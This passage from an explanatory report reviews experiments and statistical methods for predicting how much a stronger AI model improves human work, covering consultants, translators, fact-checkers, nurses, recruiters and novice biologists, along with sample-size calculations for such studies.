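| Weakest | 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
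| Strongest | 3.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | About 4.3 |

People working with the weakest models did better than either the people or the models alone, a result called complementarity that most studies don't find. Participants who had the strongest models would have got better grades by submitting the AI's answer unchanged, and many would have doubled their pay, because the average answer from these models was good enough to earn the bonus.

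Tenfold more compute raised the AI's own grade by 0.51 points (interval about 0.2 to 0.8) but changed the grade for AI-assisted work by −0.03 points (interval about −0.33 to 0.27). The two slopes differ by about 2.5 standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the results don't rule out a slow rise in the quality of assisted work.

Assisted quality on the analytical tasks does appear to rise with model release date, by 0.38 points a year. But this estimate again counts people without AI as users of a model from November 2022, and access to any model added 0.82 points on these tasks. If the models came out about two years after that date on average, that gain alone would produce a slope of about 0.4 points a year, even if all 13 models were equally helpful.

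Merali's results also imply a capability threshold above which the AI alone produces better work than a person using AI. The AI's own grade rises steadily with training compute, while the average grade for assisted work stays flat at 4.35. On Merali's fitted line, the AI's grade passes that average at about 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training compute. This estimate is very uncertain. If the AI's grades varied as much as the participants' did, the crossing could be at about seven times as much compute or one-seventh as much, even if the slope were known exactly.

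Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop once they reach it. Participants may also have been unable to tell how good their model was, because each did a single task after one practice attempt. In the formal model, improving an AI adds little if its user gives it little weight, so outcomes would barely change with the AI's strength. A hospital might need to set higher standards if its clinicians stop at "good enough", or show them evidence of a better model's accuracy if they can't recognize it themselves.

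### Why translators gained more

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Merali (2024), in a paper with the same main title, had 300 professional translators translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic with either no AI or one of 13 models. Each participant translated one text without AI and then five more under their assigned condition. Three professional translators graded each translation out of 7.

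Each tenfold increase in a model's compute cut the time per text by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. Averaged over all 13 models, access to a model raised the grade by 0.20 points, from 4.51 to 4.71, which could be chance. The weaker models therefore seem not to have improved quality. At 0.25 points per tenfold increase, translators using a model with about a sixth of the average model's compute would get the same grade as they would without a model, and those using a weaker one would get a lower grade. The weaker models might still have been worth using for the time they saved.

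Chance may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The translation study had well over a thousand graded translations, while the later study's slope for assisted quality was estimated from 167 pieces of work. Given its margin of error, the later study had only about an even chance of detecting a slope of 0.18 standard deviations.

The tasks also differed. A translator can check each of the AI's sentences against the original, but a consultant reading a polished report has no original to check against and may replace good passages with worse ones. Translators also used their model on five texts, with a practice task before each, so they had more chances to learn what it could do. They needed a grade of 6 to earn a bonus, while consultants needed a 5, which may have given translators more reason to keep improving a decent draft.

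The choice of models may also have mattered. The largest model in the translation study was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, while the later study included models from 2025. If people can improve on a model only until it becomes much better than they are, translators might reach the same plateau with newer models. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters. An experiment that gave both professions the same models, number of tasks and bonus would help separate the effects of these differences.

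Merali also split the translators into a slower and a faster half, based on how quickly they translated a text without AI. Tenfold more compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9%. An organization with mostly fast translators could therefore gain much less from an upgrade than the average result suggests.

### How people adapt to a stronger model

A better model may also help because people use it differently. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Across two experiments, 3,750 participants wrote prompts (instructions to the model) either to copy a given picture as closely as possible or to design a logo for an imaginary organization. Each participant used one randomly assigned version.

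DALL-E 3 gave better results on both tasks. To see why, Jahani and colleagues took prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them through DALL-E 3. In the copying task, this produced about half of the improvement. The other half came from the different prompts that people wrote when they had the better model. In the logo task, the model accounted for over 90% of the improvement and the different prompts for about 7%.

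*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, an earlier account of the copying experiment, reports that participants with DALL-E 3 wrote more descriptive prompts that were 24% longer, even though they didn't know which version they had. The gap between the groups widened over their ten attempts, so a study that allowed only one attempt would have understated the value of the upgrade.

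Some participants used a third version, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 automatically rewrote their prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. Rewriting helped slightly with the logos but removed much of the gain in the copying task, where it could change details the person had deliberately specified. A supplier that changes the software around a model while upgrading it could also lose much of the upgrade's benefit.

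Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple formula for who gains most from an upgrade in a task with a clear goal. Suppose θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the user's effort. The quality of the result is

1 − e^(−θsx)

and each unit of effort costs the user k. A user who chooses the most worthwhile amount of effort reaches a quality of 1 − k/(θs). An upgrade from θ₁ to θ₂ therefore adds

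(k/s) × (1/θ₁ − 1/θ₂)

so a user with half the skill gains twice as much. This fits the finding that slower translators benefited more from stronger models. The formula does less well on effort. When effort is cheap, it implies that people put in less of it as the model improves, yet the people with DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts.

These experiments used images, and doctors may not adapt their questions in the same way. But they are a reason to be cautious about testing a new release on recorded conversations. The recorded questions reflect what clinicians learned to ask the old version, so in a task with a clear goal, testing with them might show only part of what the new version could do for clinicians.

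### Two models on one fixed task

A supplier's customers usually need to compare only two versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, piloted a method for this in November 2026 and described it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

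This design has a practical advantage in recruitment because every participant gets an AI model. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to join an earlier METR trial because they didn't want to work without AI. The method also turns a difference in quality into a difference in time, which is easier to interpret than a difference in a script's speed.

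But a large saving in time can correspond to a small difference in quality. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight, while people with the newer model reached 52% after 4.4 hours. The second group would be 1.8 times as fast, but after 4.4 hours the two groups' scripts would be almost equally good. The saving matters only if someone would have spent the extra 3.6 hours to gain the last two percentage points. The pilot also used a single task, so its figure is weak evidence of how the two models affect research in general.

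An accidental experiment suggests that a stronger model may make less difference at work. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers who had used it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that these developers merged finished code into projects at nearly the same rate as before. Five model upgrades in 2026 also didn't reliably increase the rate, while starting to use a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

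The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's comparison, so the developers may have lost less capability. Their work may also have slowed during the shutdown without reducing the number of merges, either because they worked longer or because they still had to wait for colleagues to review their code. Hua's evidence is observational, so other changes during those weeks could have hidden an effect.

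### Who is stronger, the person or the AI?

Before Merali gave professionals 13 models, the best evidence on the relative strength of people and AI came from comparing different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis found that people working with AI tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. But studies with strong AI may also differ from studies with weak AI in other ways, such as the kind of task. Merali's experiment with consultants used the same tasks for every model and found much the same pattern, which makes it more likely that relative strength itself is responsible.

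Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, kept the model the same and varied the task. They compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions that tested abilities such as recalling facts, understanding long documents and detecting deception. One set was too easy for the AI. On the other eight, the majority answer of a few people was right 49.9% of the time, and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. People did better than the AI on only one of the eight, which tested whether they could spot a hidden agenda, and they got just one more question right out of 60.

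Xu and colleagues then used a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was. It was right 69.3% of the time, which is about four more correct answers in 952 questions than the AI got alone. Even a rule that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored only about 78%, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. That share would have been about 15% if people and the AI had made mistakes independently. It was probably lower because some questions are hard for both.

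The rule captured so little of the possible gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In another test, people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. About two thirds of this improvement came from questions that the AI got right on its own, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. A stronger model would raise people's accuracy in such a test by giving them more right answers to copy, but that rise would not show that they had become better at catching errors.

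Any comparison of assisted people with AI alone should use the same model for both. Anthropic reported that a team without Claude took 361 minutes to complete four tasks, and a team with Claude took 181 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 later completed the same tasks alone in under ten minutes. No team in the comparison used Opus 4.7, so the difference between 181 minutes and ten combines the effects of using a newer model and removing the people. There was also only one team in each condition, so differences between their members could explain some of the gap between the two teams.

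Persuasion experiments measure how well models change people's views, rather than how well people make decisions with a model's help. Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) found evidence of a logarithmic scaling law for political persuasion, in which each tenfold increase in a model's scale adds about the same amount of persuasive power. Merali describes this as a result about machine performance alone, because the models do the persuading and people are the audience. Greater persuasive power could help or harm assisted decisions, because clinicians who find a model more convincing will follow more of its correct advice and more of its mistakes. An evaluator therefore can't treat a rise in persuasion as a rise in assisted performance.

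### Telling a threshold from a smooth slope

The threshold in the consulting study is the point where two lines cross. Assisted performance might instead improve little over several generations of models and then jump. To look for such a jump, an evaluator can fit both a straight line and a step to the results and see which fits better. With few models, both often fit well. For example, an evaluator might test four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

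| Training compute (operations) | Average assisted grade | Straight line | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 4.0 | 3.96 | 4.05 |
| 10²³ | 4.1 | 4.22 | 4.05 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.6 | 4.48 | 4.65 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.65 |

The line is off by at most 0.12 points and the step by at most 0.05. If the next model uses ten times as much compute, it should add another 0.26 points if the line is right and nothing if the step is right. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to know each average to within about 0.1 points. That takes about 1,200 people per model if grades vary as much as they did in Merali's consulting study. Merali had about 13 people per model for the analytical tasks, which gives a margin of error of almost a full point.

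Adding participants would not show what happens between the models tested. In the example, no model lies between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, so a jump could be anywhere in that range. Models also differ in more than compute. The two better models might come from a company that trains its models to explain their answers more clearly, and the clearer explanations could cause the whole improvement.

Merali's analysis of compute treats the 316 participants as independent, but about 24 people used each model, so a model's quirks could affect all of their results. If these quirks matter, the true margins of error for the effect of compute are wider than the published ones.

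Searching for a jump after seeing the results also risks finding one that isn't there. Thirteen models have 12 gaps between them, and testing each gap separately at the 5% level could give up to a 46% chance of at least one false jump. The real figure would be lower because the tests share data, but still well above 5%. An evaluator can avoid this by naming the suspected location beforehand, such as the point where the AI starts to outperform the average clinician. It also helps to test several models on each side of that point, preferably from the same company, and check whether the line or the step better predicts the result for a model left out of the analysis.

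A hospital choosing between two particular versions can ignore the shape of the curve, but the shape matters when it wants to use past studies to decide which future releases to test.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator divides people equally between two models and observes each person once. Call the difference between the models d, measured in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

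n per group ≈ 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The following figures use effects from the experiments above.

| Comparison | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI against none, grades of consultants, analysts and managers | 0.34 | 136 |
| DALL-E 3 against DALL-E 2, copying a picture | 0.19 | 435 |
| Tenfold more compute, translators' grades | 0.18 | 485 |
| About threefold more compute, at the same rate | 0.09 | 1,940 |

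The last row may be closest to an ordinary upgrade. A two-group study would then need 3,880 people in all. Paying each of them $100, the minimum that Everett and colleagues paid each physician, would cost $388,000 before any other expenses.

An experiment with many models can need fewer people than one that compares two, because it estimates a single slope from all of them. If the models' compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about 240 people in total are enough to detect a change in the outcome of 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Comparing two groups whose models differ tenfold in compute would take 970. The saving assumes that each tenfold increase has the same effect, so an evaluator looking for a sudden jump can't rely on it.

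Repeated tasks also help, as in the translation study. If each person does m tasks, and the correlation between the results of any two tasks by the same person is ρ, the number of people needed is multiplied by

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With five tasks per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.6, so the evaluator needs about 1,160 people per group instead of 1,940. Adding more tasks per person has a limited effect because the factor can't fall below the correlation, ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would need at least 970 people per group, however many tasks each person did.

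## Predicting a new model's effect from an earlier human study

Testing each new model with people could take thousands of participants, but an evaluator may be able to reuse an old study that shows how people respond to good advice and to bad advice. If people would respond to the new model's advice in the same way, the evaluator only needs to measure how often that advice is good, which takes no participants.

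### The simple form

Suppose the hospital's clinicians make a yes/no diagnosis, and its earlier study recorded their final answers alongside the AI's. Let r be the share of their answers that were right when the AI was right, and w the share that were right when the AI was wrong. If a new model is right in a share p of cases, assisted accuracy should be

rp + w(1 − p) = w + (r − w)p

For example, suppose r is 0.92, w is 0.45 and clinicians without AI are right 78% of the time. Clinicians do better with the AI than without it if 0.45 + 0.47p is greater than 0.78, so p has to be above about 0.70. The AI alone does better than clinicians using it if p is greater than 0.45 + 0.47p, so p has to be above about 0.85.

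| AI accuracy (p) | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.732 | Clinician alone |
| 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.826 | Clinician with AI |
| 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.873 | AI alone |

These thresholds come directly from what clinicians did, so the evaluator doesn't need a theory of how they combine evidence, such as correlation neglect.

The method can also be precise. Suppose the old study had 500 independent decisions and the AI was right in 400 of them. The predicted gain from an upgrade from 80% to 90% accuracy would be 4.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. A new trial would need about 900 decisions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. But the margin of error covers only chance variation in the old study, not the possibility that clinicians would treat the new version differently.

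### Which mistakes the new model makes

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to catch than others. Suppose the old model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 100 in easy cases and 100 in hard ones. Clinicians catch 80 of the mistakes in easy cases but only 10 of those in hard cases, so w is 90/200, or 0.45.

Suppose a new model makes only 100 mistakes and r stays at 0.92. If the remaining mistakes are all in easy cases, clinicians will catch 80% of them, and assisted accuracy will be 90.8%. If they are all in hard cases, clinicians will catch only 10%, and assisted accuracy will be 83.8%. The simple formula predicts 87.3% either way. An evaluator can avoid this error by estimating r and w separately for each kind of case and combining them with the new model's accuracy on each kind.

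If people accept an AI's advice in some cases and solve the others themselves, more accurate advice helps only when they accept it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) therefore proposes training the AI to improve the performance of the human-AI team, even if this makes the AI less accurate in the cases that people solve themselves.

### A curve instead of two numbers

The simple formula ignores how confident the AI is, although people may follow a prediction of 95% more readily than one of 60%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) replaces r and w with a curve, V(x), which is the probability that a person answers a yes/no question correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the answer is yes. The estimates have to be calibrated, but if they aren't, an evaluator can correct them using past estimates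 and the true answers.

To predict assisted accuracy, the evaluator averages V(x) over all the estimates the new model gives. Suppose it gives 50% in half of the cases and 90% in the other half, and people are right 62% of the time when they see the 50% estimate and 80% of the time when they see the 90% estimate. Assisted accuracy will then be 71%, compared with 70% for the AI alone. The curve also shows that accuracy would rise to 76% if the AI decided the cases where its estimate is 90% and people decided the rest.

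Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because it contains everything a designer needs to know about people's behaviour, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see. This assumption can fail when people and the AI have the same information. Suppose an AI's estimate is 0% or 100% in every case, but the designer hides this and shows people 50%. People who have the AI's information will still get these cases right. They will do much worse when 50% is the AI's actual estimate.

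### Testing the predictions on fact-checkers

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, saw a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each one and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. They did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. When the AI was more confident than that, they would have done better to follow it.

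The researchers used this curve to predict accuracy under five arrangements. In September 2024, they tested these arrangements on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each one.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People see no estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People always see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of only three possible estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
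| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without an estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with the estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points. The last two were the easiest to get right, because the AI decided more than half of the statements and the researchers already knew how accurate it was.

The predicted uplift was much less accurate. The curve implied that seeing the AI's estimates would add 6.2 points, but it added only 3.5. Agarwal and colleagues think unassisted participants did better than predicted because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. Assisted participants did slightly worse than in July, perhaps because they judged more statements. But even a curve based on the September participants overestimated the uplift, at 5.5 points. A hospital can avoid part of this problem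 by measuring its clinicians' unaided accuracy instead of predicting it.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the July 2024 curve to predict how accurate people would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026. On a sample of 5,000 statements, Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time. The curve predicts that people who saw all of Sol's estimates would be right 83.0% of the time, up from 74.1% with GPT-4o on the same sample but still below Sol alone. It also predicts that people would be more accurate than Sol on 13.9% of the statements, but letting them decide those would raise overall accuracy only to 86.7%.

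Nobody has tested this prediction with people. It assumes that the curve would stay the same with a different AI, but Sol could search the web and the version of GPT-4o in the experiment could not. Sol may therefore have already found much of what people would find, and people would then help less with its uncertain cases than the curve predicts. Some reference answers are also wrong or ambiguous, including those for 12 of the 20 apparent Sol mistakes that the researchers checked.

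### Joint Activity Testing

A model that improves average accuracy can still be dangerous when it misleads people. Joint Activity Testing separately measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately or badly. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Ohio State University researchers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed it in 2020.

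AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the researchers' largest published test. 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with the AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, with the patient's vital signs and the AI's notes on the relevant data, or with both the estimate and the notes. The researchers measured how much more concern participants showed for patients who had emergencies than for those who didn't.

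Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. At 100% worse, participants would no longer distinguish emergencies from other patients, and beyond that they would worry more about the patients who weren't emergencies. Participants found some cases easy without AI but often got them wrong when they saw its misleading estimates. Adding notes to the estimates made no significant difference.

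A hospital could use these results to predict a new model's effect, though the researchers don't do this themselves. It would run the model on cases with known outcomes, sort the cases by how accurate or misleading the model's estimates were, and look up how the study's participants responded to estimates of that quality. If 90% of the estimates were like the most accurate ones in the study and 10% were like the most misleading ones, the hospital would predict an average improvement of about 43%, using the middle of each range. But in the 10% of cases with misleading estimates, nurses would be slightly more worried about patients who were safe than about those having an emergency. The hospital might reject the model for that reason, despite its good average.

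Most participants were students, so the exact figures may not apply to experienced nurses. But the researchers report in AI Frontiers that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will recover from them.

### When trust changes with the model

All these predictions assume people will treat the new model's advice as they treated the old model's. Suppose the hospital's clinicians hear that the new version is better and check its advice less carefully, so that w falls from 0.45 to 0.30. If the new version is right 90% of the time, assisted accuracy will be 0.858 instead of the predicted 0.873. The upgrade from 80% accuracy will still raise assisted accuracy, but by 3.2 points instead of 4.7.

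But greater trust may also raise r. At 90% accuracy, good advice is nine times as common as bad advice, so a small rise in r can make up for a large fall in w. Here r would have to rise only from 0.92 to about 0.937.

### Updates that hurt the team

Sometimes people should change how they use an AI after an update, but don't. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make worse decisions about them.

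To test whether such updates do harm, the researchers had online workers play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer for no reward. The researchers had chosen the defective objects at random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves. But workers could learn when to trust the AI, because its mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square.

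The AI was right about 80% of objects at first, so a worker who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average. A worker who knew exactly when it was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. If the updated AI's mistakes were all on objects the old AI would have gotten right, a worker who kept accepting answers only where the old AI was right would earn 0.2 cents per object.

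In the experiment, workers whose AI made new mistakes after the update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes, while those whose AI became more accurate without making new mistakes did better. A researcher using only the data from before the update would have predicted an improvement for both groups.

An evaluator can check for new mistakes without involving people. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If the old model got 800 cases right and the new one gets 750 of those right, the score is 0.94. Cases that only the new model gets right do not affect the score.

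They calculated this score for simple models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Models trained on 5,000 examples made better predictions than those trained on 200, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new mistakes during training could raise the score with little loss of accuracy. These models were far simpler than today's language models, so the figures may not apply to an AI assistant. Still, a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will keep getting the old cases right.

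### Better AI and less effort

People may also put in less effort when they have a better AI. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) includes a simple model of this, in which a recruiter can either check an application carefully and always make the right decision, or save the effort and follow the AI. Suppose the recruiter dislikes the effort of checking as much as a 10% risk of a wrong decision. If the AI has an 89% chance of being right about each applicant, the recruiter checks them all and is always right. If the AI has a 91% chance, the recruiter checks none and is right only 91% of the time, so the better AI saves the recruiter effort but gives the employer worse decisions.

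Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice round, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

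Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and their decisions were less accurate on average. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is therefore fairly weak, and weaker than the evidence that it reduced effort.

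More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% AI and worse with the 85% AI. A prediction from an earlier study could therefore be wrong for a hospital whose clinicians are much more or less experienced than the study's participants.

In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. The curve V(x) already includes the effect of this drop in effort, because it measures their accuracy in both cases. But a curve measured with the old model can't show what happens if clinicians hear that the new version is excellent and start checking every case less carefully.

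### Repeated exposure

People's behaviour can change even if the model stays the same. The radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed, for example, rejected far fewer of the AI's findings by the second year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

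They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that, after six months, clinicians who have never used an assistant are right 78% of the time, and those using it for the first time are right 84% of the time. Clinicians who have used it throughout are right 81% of the time if they still have it and 74% if they have just lost it.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +6 points |
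| Habituation | Continuous use against first use | −3 points |
| Global | Continuous use against no use | +3 points |
| Skilling | Losing the assistant after continuous use against no use | −4 points |

A one-day study measures roughly the immediate effect, so in this example it would predict twice the benefit clinicians get after six months. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning some people to use the assistant throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. Randomly choosing which cases come with advice can bias the result, because advice on earlier cases may affect the same person's later decisions.

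The skilling effect can make an AI look more useful than it is. In the simple example, clinicians who are right 78% of the time without AI benefit from an assistant only if its accuracy is above 70%. If they lose some skill and their accuracy falls to 74%, the threshold drops to about 62%. An assistant with 65% accuracy would then seem to help, but only because the clinicians had become worse at working without it.

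Wang and Baiocchi assume the model doesn't change during the trial. Their design could show whether r and w had stopped changing under the old version, but not whether they would change again after an upgrade.

### Changes that make an old study unusable

An old study can still be useful after people's behaviour has changed, as long as the change wouldn't affect the decision about whether to upgrade. Suppose the hospital's new version is right 90% of the time and r is still 0.92. Even if clinicians caught none of its mistakes, they would be right 82.8% of the time, compared with 78% without AI and 82.6% with the old version. If average accuracy is all that matters, the hospital can choose the upgrade without knowing w. But if w stayed at 0.45 and r fell below about 0.87, clinicians would be right less often with the new version than with the old one.

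A new way of presenting the advice can change both r and w. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes experiments with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, with little net benefit over showing the AI's confidence. Suppose explanations raise r by 2 points and lower w by 8. These effects cancel out if the AI is right 80% of the time, but explanations add 1.5 points at 95% accuracy and subtract 2 points at 60%. If a supplier adds explanations along with a new model, you can't predict the result from an old study without them.

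The results may not apply to a different group of users either. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The radiologists in Agarwal's earlier study also gave it too little weight, but not because of overconfidence. Training that worked for one group might do little for the other, and a response curve from online participants is a poor guide to how radiologists would respond.

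An old study also can't show how people respond to kinds of advice they never saw. If the old model never gave a risk estimate above 90%, the study has no data on what clinicians do when they see 99%. The same is true of new kinds of mistakes, such as a convincing summary that includes a test the patient never had. Clinicians might have caught most of the old model's mistakes by noticing its poor reasoning, which won't help if the new model's mistakes are well argued.

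Finally, r and w apply only when the AI gives a recommendation that is clearly right or wrong. If the hospital replaces an assistant that recommends a diagnosis with one that discusses the case or drafts a treatment plan, the new assistant's advice may be partly right, and clinicians may accept some of it and rewrite the rest. The hospital would then need a new study that measures the quality of the final decision.

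## How well benchmarks and simulated users predict what people achieve

A benchmark costs little to run on a new model, and so does a simulation in which a second AI plays the user. If either test could predict what people achieve with the model, the hospital could skip most human studies. But in large trials in biology and medicine, models that did very well on cheap tests gave people little or no measurable help. Better models have helped people more in programming and in written tests, though often by less than you would expect from the models' own scores.

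### Novices in a biology laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialized questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists got 22.1% right on questions in their own areas of expertise. Results like this raised the concern that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology.

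Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, using low-risk materials. They had to work out which methods and supplies to use. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had access to AI.

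The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The nonprofit that ran the trial gives the results for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

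| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The largest difference was 14 percentage points, in growing cells, with a margin of error of about 15 points. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

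Most experts had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The forecasters were biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
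|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since the confidence interval for the group with AI runs from about 2% to 13%. The median forecaster also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial was too small to rule out. The trial is stronger evidence about how hard the tasks were for novices than about how much AI helped them.

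### Why the trial and the benchmark disagreed

AI may have helped by an amount too small for the trial to detect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people per group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each participant went through many of the steps and a few capable people could raise the rates for all of them.

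The novices may also have got less help from the models than they could have. They had four hours of general training in using AI. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model work out what went wrong. However, people who used AI more weren't clearly better at growing cells. That comparison is weak evidence either way, because its margin of error is wide and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

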